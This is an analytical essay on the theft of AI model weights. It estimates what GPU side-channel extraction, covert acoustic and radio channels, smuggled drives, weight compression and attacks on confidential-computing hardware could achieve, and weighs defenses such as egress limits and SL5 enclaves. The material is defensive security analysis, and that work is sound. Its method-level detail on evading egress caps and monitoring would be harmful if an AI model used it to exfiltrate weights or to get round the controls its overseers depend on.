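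They also had to take apart the compiled program to find out in what order the GPU added up the products. On a practice board with identical hardware, they changed one weight at a time to find when each one leaked. Because the GPU's clock was unsteady, they had to line up millions of traces afterwards.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Time to record traces | 10 days | 1 day |
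| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The network was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition model with millions of parameters, but its weights were random rather than trained. The team knew every input to the network.

The same traces can be used to find all the weights, so a larger model mainly requires more computing. Each 16-bit weight had about 35,000 possible values and took six minutes to find. At that rate, 5 million weights would take 57 years on one computer, or three weeks on a thousand. The BarraCUDA team thought they lacked the resources to extract all the weights, but that a state or a well-funded company would have them. This is believable for a model with 5 million weights if the deeper layers are as easy to extract as the first two. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take a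 million computers 32 years, though a better algorithm could reduce that.

Larger chips also make the recording harder. A GPU's processing units come in blocks. The Jetson Nano has one block, the Orin Nano has eight, and a data-center GPU has over a hundred. The team suggests covering the blocks with several probes at once. Someone would have to open the server and get the probes past its cooling system without anyone noticing.

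### A language model from one meter away

In *Kraken*, most of the same researchers (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Large models depend on these cores, which *BarraCUDA* had not covered. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32, and the calculations in a group often use the same weights on different inputs. The researchers predicted the emission of the whole group instead of a single calculation, which matched the measured emissions much better.

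They used a probe at the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano to recover all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They give the average number of traces as 100,000 in one sentence and 300,000 in another. Combining three leaks from each trace reduced the number to about 10,000 for one weight. They contrast this with the millions that *BarraCUDA* required, which slightly overstates the improvement, since *BarraCUDA* also averaged about 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of board. The main advance was doing this on Tensor Cores at a higher clock speed.

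The far-field test used an ordinary gaming card, the RTX 4090, running Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model from Meta with about a billion weights. The antenna stood 100 centimeters from the chip, with a pane of glass in between. The model processed 4,000 different inputs 500 times each, which gave 2 million traces, and the repeats were averaged.

They then looked for the eighth weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer, assuming they already knew the first seven. The GPU adds up eight products before it stores the result, so this assumption left only one unknown, with 5,106 possible values.

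The *key rank* is the number of wrong values that score higher than the right one. It was 0, 4 and 11 for the three weights, so an attacker who took the top candidate each time would have gotten only one of them right. Random guessing would give an average rank of about 2,550, so the emissions clearly contained information about the weights. The three weights together contain at most 37 bits of information.

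Without the seven known weights, the attacker would also have to guess the sum of the other seven products, which leaves up to 18 trillion combinations to search for each weight. The search works only if the attacker can hold the other inputs fixed. In the near-field test, the team isolated one weight by setting three of every four inputs to zero. An attacker can't do this with a language model, because the model turns each token, or piece of text, into a fixed list of numbers, and the attacker can't change one number without changing others.

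The Kraken paper says that exploiting the far-field leak is "not yet practical", that extracting all the layers of a model is still an open problem, and that metal shielding would stop the far-field signal. It also considers an easier theft than copying a frontier model. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and a thief who has the public model needs to steal only those.

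### What a perfect observer could recover

The strongest evidence against full extraction comes from *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026). Horvath, Batina and Yarom worked on this paper and on both attacks. The paper tested how well correlation power analysis would work with perfect equipment by simulating an observer who sees exactly how many bits flip at every step, with no noise. The simulation used trained models and counted the errors that build up as the attacker moves from layer to layer.

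| Target | Layers | Secret | Noise-free traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, the standard cipher | – | 16-byte key | Under 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

For the networks, these are the numbers needed to make a copy that classifies images as accurately as the original. An exact copy is harder to make, and even 150,000 traces did not recover every weight of the eight-layer network.

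VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so the difference between them comes from depth. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, but the third took 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number of traces kept doubling with each layer, the fortieth would take over 100 trillion. Nobody has tested whether language models follow this pattern. But GPT-3 already had 96 layers in 2020, and Qaiss and colleagues think their methods are unlikely to scale to such models.

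One cause is rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so two different weights can produce the same stored total. Suppose the computer keeps three digits, the input is 2, and the attacker wants to know whether the weight is 0.412 or 0.413. The computer then adds either 0.824 or 0.826 to the old total. If the old total is 1.50, the new one is 2.32 or 2.33, and the attacker can tell the weights apart. If the old total is 157, the new one is 158 either way, which Qaiss and colleagues call a collision. Neighboring values of a weight collided on about half the inputs by the second step of a sum and on nearly all of them late in a long sum. The attacker cannot determine a weight's exact value if a wrong value gives the same flips as the right one on every input.

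The other cause is that the data become less varied from layer to layer. The attacker needs varied inputs to separate good guesses from bad ones. A good cipher provides them at every stage, because it scrambles its input into values that look random. An image classifier instead discards information as it reduces a detailed picture to a label such as "cat". Many networks also turn every negative value into zero between layers. If an input is always zero, its weight never affects the total, so no number of traces will reveal the weight.

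The rounding problem may be smaller for language models. Qaiss and colleagues simulated 16-bit totals, but the GPU in the *Kraken* test kept its totals in 32 bits, which preserves many more digits. They also note that models with whole-number weights might be easier to attack, but they did not test any. Kimi K3's download size works out to about 4.5 bits per parameter, so an attacker may have far fewer values to try for each weight of a frontier model than the 35,000 in *BarraCUDA*.

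### An approximate copy is easier

A cipher key with one wrong bit is useless, but a neural network with many slightly wrong weights can still work well. Rounding hides the exact weight from the attacker, but it also keeps the attacker's mistake from affecting the rest of the network, since two weights that nearly always give the same total are nearly interchangeable. Turning negative values into zero removes more errors, because a wrong negative number and the right one both become zero. A weight whose input is always zero can have any value without affecting the output.

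That is why 5,000 traces were enough to make a working copy of the eight-layer network, while 150,000 were not enough to make an exact one. A partial copy is also useful, because keeping the recovered layers and retraining the others took much less training data than training the whole network from scratch.

Noise removes most of this advantage. Even a small amount raised the number of traces needed for a working copy of the eight-layer network about a hundredfold. To set a realistic level, the team adjusted the noise in their simulation until it reproduced the results of *BarraCUDA*. At that level, even 12.24 million traces recovered only 33.9% of the first-layer weights of a trained EfficientNet-B0 and 1.74% of the second-layer weights. The recovery rates in the run that matched *BarraCUDA* were about 86% and 76%, but that network had random weights, and the simulation gave the attacker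 the correct value of every earlier weight.

The simulations also give a rough estimate of how many traces an attacker would need to copy a whole small network. With noise at 16 on the team's scale, 800,000 traces were not enough for a working copy of the eight-layer network. The realistic level is 850, about 2,800 times the noise power. If the number of traces grows in proportion, the attacker would need more than 2 billion, or about three years of recording at the speed of *BarraCUDA*. This estimate assumes a network with 550,000 weights and a probe right beside the chip.

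### From 1 meter to 100 meters

No one has published a test at the distance of a data center's fence, but the inverse-square rule allows an estimate. The signal's power is 10,000 times lower (40 dB) at 100 meters than at 1 meter. For a signal this weak, the correlation falls to a hundredth, so the number of traces needed rises 10,000-fold, in proportion to the loss of power. The 2 million traces in *Kraken* would become 20 billion.

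*BarraCUDA* recorded 20 million traces in ten days, or 2 million a day. At that speed:

| Case | Loss from distance, less antenna gain | Traces | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 meter, as in *Kraken* | 0 dB | 2 million | 1 day |
| 100 meters, free space | 40 dB | 20 billion | 27 years |
| The same with 16 dB of extra antenna gain | 24 dB | 500 million | 8 months |
| 100 meters inside an ordinary office building | 66 dB | 8 trillion | 11,000 years |

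The last two rows use Kuhn's figures for a group of six antennas and for losses on an office floor. All the times are for making a good guess at only three weights, when the attacker already knows the seven before each one. The attacker could use the same traces to guess other weights, but would probably need more traces for each deeper layer.

The estimate assumes that the noise at the receiver stays the same, that the emission does not change over months or years, and that the spy can line up billions of faint traces precisely enough to add them together. It also assumes that the inverse-square rule already holds at 1 meter. Kraken calculates that the far field begins about 1 centimeter from the chip, but if the whole card acts as the antenna, it begins at around 2 meters. The paper's measurements are consistent with the rule but do not confirm it. A million traces at 25 centimeters, without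 the glass, gave better results than 2 million at 100 centimeters. The rule predicts an advantage of a factor of 16, but the paper does not measure how large the advantage was.

A state could have better antennas, better receivers and unpublished methods. An improvement of 40 dB would cancel the loss from distance, but the spy would still only match the result that *Kraken* reported at 1 meter.

### Thousands of GPUs at once

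*Kraken* involved a single GPU. An antenna 100 meters from a data center would pick up thousands of GPUs at similar strength, and for a spy trying to read one of them, the rest would be noise.

How much this matters depends on what limited reception at 1 meter. If the limit was noise in the receiver, distance multiplies the number of traces needed by the full factor of 10,000, and the neighboring GPUs add little noise because their signals also arrive very weak. If the limit was other activity on the same GPU, distance alone does less harm because the signal and that noise fade together, but 10,000 similar GPUs produce 10,000 times as much of the noise. Either way, a spy needs about 10,000 times as many traces for a campus of 10,000 GPUs as for the test at 1 meter. With 100,000 GPUs, the factor is between 10,000 and 100,000. These estimates assume that all the GPUs run at the same frequency.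 Small differences between their clocks would help the spy a little.

A more directional antenna could pick up emissions from fewer GPUs. But at the frequency used in *Kraken*, it would have to be about 12 meters across to single out a meter-wide rack from 100 meters away.

Collecting more traces may not reduce some of the noise. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, studied a programmable chip that multiplies the same input by several weights at once. Because these calculations share an input, their emissions are correlated, and averaging does not remove them. In simulations, wrong weight values began to score higher than the right one when about 15 units worked in parallel, and on the real chip eight were enough. They concluded that the attacker then needs a probe close enough to pick up only a few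 units.

A distant antenna can't do that. *Kraken* shows that parallel work does not hide everything, perhaps because the team predicted the emission of a whole group. But we would also expect the key ranks of 4 and 11 if related calculations had pushed a few wrong values to the top. If so, some of the 20 billion traces would be wasted.

### The spy has to know the inputs

Every successful test relied on known inputs, because without them the attacker can't predict an emission. In a data center, other people supply the inputs. A spy could become a customer and send prompts, but couldn't control which GPUs process them or when, and the service usually processes them together with other customers' prompts. It may also store the results for text it has already processed, in which case repeating a prompt 500 times won't make the GPU repeat the calculation. Sending billions of prompts would be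 expensive and easy to notice.

Even a known prompt does not give the spy known inputs. The numbers that enter the first layer come from a table that lists the values for each token, and this table is part of the model's weights. The *Kraken* team could look it up because Llama is public. With a secret model, the spy would have to recover the table first. (The prompts and the model's answers can be targets themselves, as in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026).)

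Listening during training would be even less useful. The spy would not know the training data in each batch. The weights also change after every step, and adding up millions of traces works only if they stay the same throughout.

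## How long would terabytes of weights take to leave by a hidden channel?

A spy with an implant or a hostile program inside the data center may be able to read the weights file directly instead of inferring the weights from a GPU's emissions. Even if nobody notices, the spy still has to get the data out, and the time this takes depends only on the size of the file and the speed of the channel.

One terabyte (TB) is 8 trillion bits. At 1,000 bits per second, sending it takes 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. This table gives the times for other speeds, with a laboratory channel that reached each one:

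| Rate | Time for 1 TB | Channel and distance | Sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits/s | 12,700 years | Ultrasound between laptops, 8.2 m | Software only |
| 100 bits/s | 2,500 years | Radio from memory chips, 7 m | Software only |
| 1,000 bits/s | 250 years | Radio from memory chips, 6 m | Software only |
| 5,000 bits/s | 51 years | Radio from memory chips, with many errors | Software only |
| 100,000 bits/s | 2.5 years | Radio from memory chips, through a 15 cm wall | Software only |
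| 180,000 bits/s | 17 months | Ultrasound in air, 6 m | Purpose-built |
| 300,000 bits/s | 10 months | Radio from memory chips, antenna close by | Software only |
| 800,000 bits/s | 4 months | Ultrasound in air, 0.7 m | Purpose-built |
| 17 million bits/s | 5 days | Sound through 6 cm of steel | Purpose-built |

The Gunman typewriter bug, at 20 bits per second, belongs in the top row. Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, would take about 50% longer in every row.

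These times assume the channel runs day and night without a fault. Delay also matters more for a model than for most secrets, because a model loses value as better ones come out. A thief who needs 51 years will get nothing useful, and even ten months may be too long.

### Channels that need only software

Software can make an ordinary part of a computer act as a transmitter, so a search of the machine finds no extra hardware. The spy still needs a receiver nearby.

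The slowest of these channels use sound. Hanspach and Goetz (2014), in *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air*, sent about 20 bits per second over 8.2 meters with the speakers and microphones of ordinary laptops. They reached 19.7 meters with sound slightly below the ultrasonic range, and could also pass a message from laptop to laptop. Servers rarely have speakers, but *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020) describes sending up to 50 bits per second over 2.5 meters with the noise of a computer's power supply. A more recent channel, in *SPECTER* (2026), uses a computer's control of its USB power, at rates so low that the paper covers only short, valuable secrets.

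Radio from memory chips is much faster. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) received 100 bits per second at 7 meters with no errors, and 1,000 at 3 meters with 2 to 4% of the bits wrong. At 5,000 bits per second and above, the error rate was mostly over 5%, which Guri considers too high to be effective. A patient thief might still use such a channel, because error correction can in theory deliver about 70% of the data when 5% of the bits are wrong at random.

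*A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2022) reports the record speed for software alone. Its comparison of about 20 channels lists its own at 300,000 bits per second and 6 meters, but these figures come from different tests. The channel reached 300,000 bits per second with the antenna close to the computer, and 1,000 at 6 meters. A terabyte would take ten months at the faster rate and 250 years at the slower one. A 15-centimeter office wall itself made little difference, and with the computer half a meter behind it, the channel carried 100,000 bits per second with less than 0.5% errors.

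The longest range in the comparison is 250 meters, for a radio channel that carried 14 bits per second. At that speed, 1 TB would take 18,000 years to send.

Results for power lines also depend on where the spy listens. The 1,000 bits per second that MIRI cites comes from *PowerHammer* (2018), which tested a desktop PC with a sensor clamped around its power cable. A server sent only 100 bits per second without errors, and at 500 about a quarter of the bits were wrong. At the building's electrical panel, where a spy might hide a sensor more easily, the rate was 10 bits per second.

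None of these experiments used a GPU server. Zhan and colleagues ran their sender on computers that were mostly idle, and Guri notes that heavy memory use by other programs can disrupt the signal. A busy AI server among thousands of others would probably be a worse transmitter than a desktop PC in an office. But it draws far more power, so its power cable might carry a stronger signal.

A spy could also infect many machines. If 100 servers each sent a different part of the file at 1,000 bits per second, and the receiver could tell their signals apart, the total rate would be 100,000 bits per second.

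### Channels that need hidden hardware

A purpose-built transmitter is much faster. Jiang and Wright (*Indoor airborne ultrasonic wireless communication using OFDM methods*, 2017) used ultrasound to send 180,000 bits per second through 6 meters of air, 9,000 times the rate between the laptops. At 11 meters they reached 45,000 bits per second. Their transmitter and receiver needed a clear line of sight and a separate wireless link to stay synchronized, so a spy who copied the setup would also have to hide a radio signal.

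Sound travels better in metal. *A high-performance ultrasonic system for the simultaneous transmission of data and power* (Lawry, Wilt and colleagues, 2013) describes a channel that carried 17.37 million bits per second through a steel wall 63.5 millimeters thick. The system also delivered 50 watts through the wall, so the device on the far side needed no battery. It was meant for places such as submarines, where people want to avoid drilling holes for cables. Its main drawback for a spy is that someone has to attach matching devices to both sides of the wall.

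Power cables are another fast route. MIRI points out that household modems send several million bits per second over them. At 5 million, 1 TB takes 19 days. Filters help, but they have to let the power through, and typical ones also pass frequencies up to several thousand hertz. If a filter passes 10,000 hertz, each cable can carry 10,000 bits per second when the signal is as strong as the noise, or about 67,000 when it is 100 times as strong. In MIRI's example, a group of eight racks has 64 power cables. A spy with a sender and a receiver on every cable could get 640,000 to 4.3 million bits per second past the filters, so 1 TB would take between three weeks and five months. MIRI proposes adding noise to the cables, which it expects would cut the rate to tens of bits per second per cable.

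All the laboratory channels above 100,000 bits per second worked over 6 meters or less. This short range is less limiting than it sounds, because the channel only has to carry data from the isolated machines to something connected to the outside world. If a receiver in the next room has access to an office or mobile phone network, it can use that network to send the data on quickly over any distance.

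### How fast could a reflected beam be?

The NSA's old CTX4000 radar had a bandwidth of up to 45 MHz. It read screens, but suppose that an implant with access to the weights used a similar beam to send them. Unlike a simple reflector, the implant could correct errors. The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the highest possible rate. If the reflected signal is exactly as strong as the noise, the ratio is 1 and

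C = 45,000,000 × log₂(1 + 1) = 45 million bits per second

At that rate, 1 TB takes about two days. At −20 dB, where the signal has a hundredth of the noise's power, the limit is

C = 45,000,000 × log₂(1 + 0.01) ≈ 650,000 bits per second

and 1 TB takes some 140 days.

A reflected signal fades with the fourth power of distance, so small changes in position matter a great deal. The table assumes that signal and noise are equal at 10 meters, which is an arbitrary starting point, and that nothing stands in the way:

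| Distance | Signal relative to noise | Highest rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 m | +20 dB | 300 million bits/s | 7 hours |
| 10 m | 0 dB | 45 million bits/s | 2 days |
| 32 m | −20 dB | 650,000 bits/s | 140 days |
| 100 m | −40 dB | 6,500 bits/s | 39 years |

More bandwidth would not help much, because a wider band also lets in more noise. Ten times the bandwidth with the same signal power would raise the limit at 10 meters from 45 to 62 million bits per second, and at 32 meters it would add almost nothing. To get a much higher rate, the spy would have to move closer, use better antennas or use a more powerful beam.

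These are upper limits, and nobody has published a system that reaches them with a hidden implant. But they are not absurd, because Granier and colleagues' reflector copied 100 million bits per second at 3 meters, though with many errors.

The weights are too large to steal through slow channels, including most of those that need only software. But a spy who can put the right hardware within a few meters of the machines could take a terabyte in days.

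### Capping the official exit

A hidden channel is only necessary if the ordinary network is a worse option, and an AI company's network is extremely fast. At a billion bits per second, 1 TB takes a little over two hours to leave. An *egress limit*, an enforced cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time, is meant to make the ordinary network a slow way out too.

The same division as in the first table gives the cap. To keep 1 TB from leaving in less than a year, the owner has to limit total outflow to about 254,000 bits (32 kilobytes) per second. The cap works even if the attacker controls every computer inside, as long as they can't change the device that enforces it.

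Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, set out the idea in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He proposed using cables that physically cannot carry data quickly, with several independent monitors to count the data that passes. He gave a 25% chance that this could cheaply stop anyone from taking the weights unless they breached the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that a serious effort to restrict uploads would be a useful defense even without a strong guarantee.

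Anthropic made egress limits part of its security in 2025, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026). The limits are part of ASL-3, the company's stricter set of protections for more capable models.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further and confines the most sensitive models to "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that the weights can't get out in a useful time "even if attempts go undetected". Each organization must choose its own limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, as the standard doesn't give a number.

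An egress limit doesn't stop hidden channels, but comparing their rates with the limit shows which ones matter. If the limit is 254,000 bits per second, a hidden channel of 1,000 bits per second adds 0.4% to what a thief can take, while a channel through a steel wall at 17 million bits per second makes the limit irrelevant. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI clusters, accepts that stopping every bit is probably futile and does not regard bulk theft as the remaining risk. That is reasonable if someone has already dealt with the fast channels, and the paper treats physical isolation of the cluster as a separate requirement.

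### Customers may need as much data as a thief

The main objection is that companies sell their models' output, which also has to leave the data center. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, a large public model, produce at most about 1.4 megabytes of text per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would get 1 TB out in eight days, and a large campus has many such groups of GPUs.

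Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, reach a bleaker figure of about one day for a whole company. They estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 TB, so a limit that lets all the text through would also let the weights out in a day. The text estimate counts a trillion tokens at two bytes each as 500 GB instead of 2 TB, and correcting this would raise it to 4 TB a day. It also assumes that half of all tokens are output. A reader's comment suggests 10%, which would bring the corrected total down to 0.8 TB. So 1 TB a day is a fair guess, but it could easily be several times too high or too low.

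Greenblatt had been more hopeful in 2024, partly because he expected much larger models. His example was a 100 TB GPT-6 that writes a short book for every person on Earth. With very good compression, the books would come to 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the same books would be six times as large as the weights.

One reply is to shrink the text before it leaves. A small model, which the company can afford to lose, runs on both sides of the boundary and predicts each next token. The sender then transmits only the information that the prediction lacks. A token to which the small model gives a probability of p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so one with a 50% probability costs 1 bit and one with 99% costs less than 0.02 bits. Rinberg and colleagues tested this and two more drastic methods:

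| What leaves the protected system | Time to steal 1 TB |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed text | 1 day |
| Text compressed with a general small model | 5 days |
| Text compressed with a small model trained for the topic | 10 days |
| Answers that the large model first rewrites as briefly as possible | 20 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers per question | 250 days |

In the last method, the small model drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it for the large model to answer. The large model can work out the questions from the prompt, so only its ten answers, one bit each, have to leave. This method isn't ready for use, because on harder tests it fixed only 7 to 38% of the problems that the small model had gotten wrong and the large one could solve.

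The same arithmetic gives a much worse result for pictures and video. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that someone who only reads text receives about 240,000 bits a day, while someone who also uses images, voice and half an hour of video receives 9.2 billion. They suggest keeping the systems that generate images and sound apart from the language model, so that only text has to leave the most protected machines.

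The SL5 standard instead proposes letting less data out. A company can discard the model's intermediate reasoning, summarize results before they leave, or move whole projects inside the enclave. This suits the standard's main case, a company that uses its best model for its own research. It works much less well for a company with hundreds of millions of customers, and the standard says that other controls are necessary if the outputs are not much smaller than the model.

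Finally, the "one day" estimate assumes that the thief takes over all the output. Customers would get nothing, and somebody would notice quickly. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to hide the data in normal answers, which leaves only a small part of the capacity. That is a good reason to expect slower theft, but it depends on someone noticing and reacting. A hard cap was appealing because it would limit theft even if nobody did.

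### Compressing the weights

Companies already compress their models, but the compressed model must still run efficiently. A thief without that constraint can compress the model further, until it barely works, send it, and then repair it with some additional training.

Brown and colleagues claim 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". What they tested is more modest. They compressed two small public models, retrained them briefly, and gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%:

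| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The "16-fold" result, at 1.15 bits, is really 14-fold. The larger model lost much more, though it also got only a twentieth as much retraining. The paper's largest figure, 160-fold for Llama-3-70B, comes from measuring how far the compressed weights differed from the originals, without full tests of whether the model still worked.

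Kimi K3's files already use only about 4.5 bits per weight, so compressing them to 1.15 bits would shrink them less than fourfold. That would cut the time in the first table's 100,000 bits per second row from 2.5 years to eight months. A 14-fold reduction, which starts from 16 bits per weight, would cut it to 67 days. At 1,000 bits per second, the theft would still take 65 years with the smaller reduction and 18 years with the larger one.

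If 160-fold compression worked on a frontier model stored at 16 bits per weight, a channel carrying 1,000 bits per second could leak 1 TB of weights in 19 months, and many channels that look harmless would not be. The test on the smaller Qwen model makes this doubtful, because that model had already lost 8 points at 0.58 bits per weight, and 160-fold compression would leave 0.1. But Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, and nobody has published a test on a model with trillions of weights.

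Compressing the weights also undoes much of what the defender gains by compressing text. If the company's text compression stretches the transfer from one day to ten, shrinking the weights fourfold cuts it to two and a half days, and shrinking them 14-fold cuts it to 17 hours.

For a thief who hides data in normal answers to fake customers, Brown and colleagues give the time in days as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

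M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each customer receives per day, N is the number of fake customers, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The assumed values are a 3.6 TB model, 240,000 bits per customer per day, 200,000 fake customers, and one tenth of each answer carrying hidden data. The theft would then take 6,000 days without compression and about 430 days with the 14-fold reduction.

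They also assume that the company has a 0.1% chance of catching the thief each day, so the chance of success over T days is 0.999^T. That is 0.2% for 6,000 days and 65% for 430 days. The 65% depends almost entirely on the guess about detection, because it falls to about 1% if the daily chance of being caught is 1%.

Greenblatt suggests that the defender regularly rearrange the weights in ways that don't affect the model's output, so that fragments stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could realign one layer of a small model with little compute, but realigning all the layers at once looked much harder. They also found that training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress.

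### Carrying out a drive

A drive in someone's pocket avoids all of these limits. If it can write 1 gigabyte per second, copying 1 TB takes 17 minutes. If the thief then needs ten minutes to walk out of the building, the average rate is about 5 billion bits per second, nearly 300 times that of the channel through the steel wall. The NSA's copies of embassy hard drives suggest that this kind of theft is possible in practice.

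Greenblatt's 25% estimate explicitly excludes this case. He proposes building the data center with a single entrance and letting nothing leave except people, whom guards would search and scan. Staff would work in groups of five and watch each other. He concedes that scanners may miss storage that contains no metal, and that a builder could leave a small robot in the walls to drill its way out later. He still thinks forcing a thief to try something like this is a big win. He is probably right, because physical theft puts someone at greater risk of arrest than remote theft does.

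The SL5 standard also allows some drives to leave legitimately. Any transfer too large for an enclave's cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, including the weights if a company wants to run the model in a second building. Guards therefore have to know which drives are allowed to leave, and the company has to make sure nobody can decrypt them on the way.

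## What valuable secrets are small enough for a slow channel?

An encrypted drive protects the weights only as long as nobody else has the key. An AES-256 key is just 256 bits long. The Gunman typewriter bug, which sent 20 bits per second, could transmit one in about 13 seconds.

An AI company has many other small secrets. The text sizes in this table assume six bytes per word:

| Secret | Size | Where it appears | Time at 20 bits/s | Time at 5,000 bits/s |
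|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password of 16 characters | 128 bits | Keyboards, memory of office computers | 6 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | Key servers, memory of machines that load the weights | 13 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Prompt or answer of 500 words | 3 kilobytes | Users' screens, AI servers | 20 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Research memo of 10,000 words | 60 kilobytes | Researchers' screens, shared documents | 7 hours | 2 minutes |
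| Small fine-tuning adapter | 50 megabytes | AI servers, storage | 8 months | 22 hours |

A terabyte of weights would take 51 years in the last column.

Defenses designed to protect the weights do almost nothing to protect a key. An egress limit low enough that 1 TB takes a year to leave still lets a key out in a thousandth of a second. To hold back a key for a year, the limit would have to be less than one bit a day. Distance doesn't help much either. The radio channel with a range of 250 meters carries 14 bits per second, so it can send a key in 18 seconds, or a hundred copies in half an hour if the receiver needs them to correct errors.

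Keys are also much easier than weights to infer from emissions, as the simulations by Qaiss and colleagues showed.

### The thief also needs the ciphertext

The key is useless without the *ciphertext*, the encrypted copy of the weights. The ciphertext is as large as the weights, so someone still has to steal a terabyte of data.

But a spy could get the terabyte and the key from different places. Encrypted copies may be in backups or on drives that travel between buildings, where egress limits don't apply. A spy could steal a drive from a courier and get the key months later from an implant in the data center. Changing the key in the meantime would not help, because the old key still opens the stolen copy, so the company also has to protect or destroy its old keys.

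The thief needs nearly all of the key. If 40 of the 256 bits are missing and the thief knows which ones, a computer can try all of the remaining possibilities, about a trillion, but if half the bits are missing, there are too many possibilities for any computer to try.

The draft SL5 standard asks companies to require two people's approval for sensitive operations with keys. It suggests enforcing this with *split knowledge*, where nobody holds the whole key, so a spy who compromises one person gets only a part. This helps less against an implant in the machine that combines the parts.

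A password is similarly limited, because it is useful only to someone who can reach the system it opens. A spy outside an air-gapped network can't use a password for it, and many companies also require a physical security key. But where a password is enough, a few seconds of close access can let a spy do the rest by ordinary remote hacking, with all of an employee's permissions.

### When the chip holds the key

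A chip can store a key and use it to decrypt data without releasing it to other software, so a hostile program on the machine has no key to send. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes keys that the software managing the server cannot reach and that disappear when the GPU resets. These keys protect data during one session, so a thief who obtained one could not use it to decrypt a stored copy of the weights.

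The key to the stored copy still has to get to the machine. *Confidential computing*, a set of chip features that protect data while a machine processes it, handles this with *attestation*. The machine sends a signed report stating that its hardware is genuine and properly configured, and the owner releases the key only if the report is valid. Nvidia's latest GPUs also release their own session keys only after successful attestation, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

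This creates another valuable small secret, the key that signs the reports. Anyone who has it can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation key of an AMD server processor, the EPYC Milan.

Hardware-held keys also don't keep the weights encrypted all the time. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory even under confidential computing, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. The GPU protects them there only by controlling which software may read them. A thief who defeats that control doesn't need a key, but must still get a terabyte of plaintext out.

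### The 2025 attacks on protected memory

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing. Each uses an *interposer*, a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Memory | Access required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | The server's motherboard | Secrets from protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | The server's memory | Defeated Intel's SGX protection |
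| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | The server's memory, plus control of its operating system | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, signing keys from protected AMD systems |

These attacks are cheap. The device for Battering RAM cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. The university suggests that maintenance staff could give an attacker access, and says that the attack leaves no trace. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say their setup cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000 for such equipment. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without any protection. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

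AMD and Intel do not plan to fix the problem. AMD announced no countermeasures in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Nvidia's position is less clear. Two months before TEE.fail came out, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against interposers on memory as one of Nvidia's goals, but they excluded "sophisticated physical attacks" and left protection of the server's main memory to the maker of its processor.

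Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these protections are supposed to guard against physical access. This matters more to a company that rents servers than to one with its own guarded data center, which can reasonably rely on its guards to keep interposers out. The renter may be using confidential computing because it does not trust the operator, who can open any server at any time.

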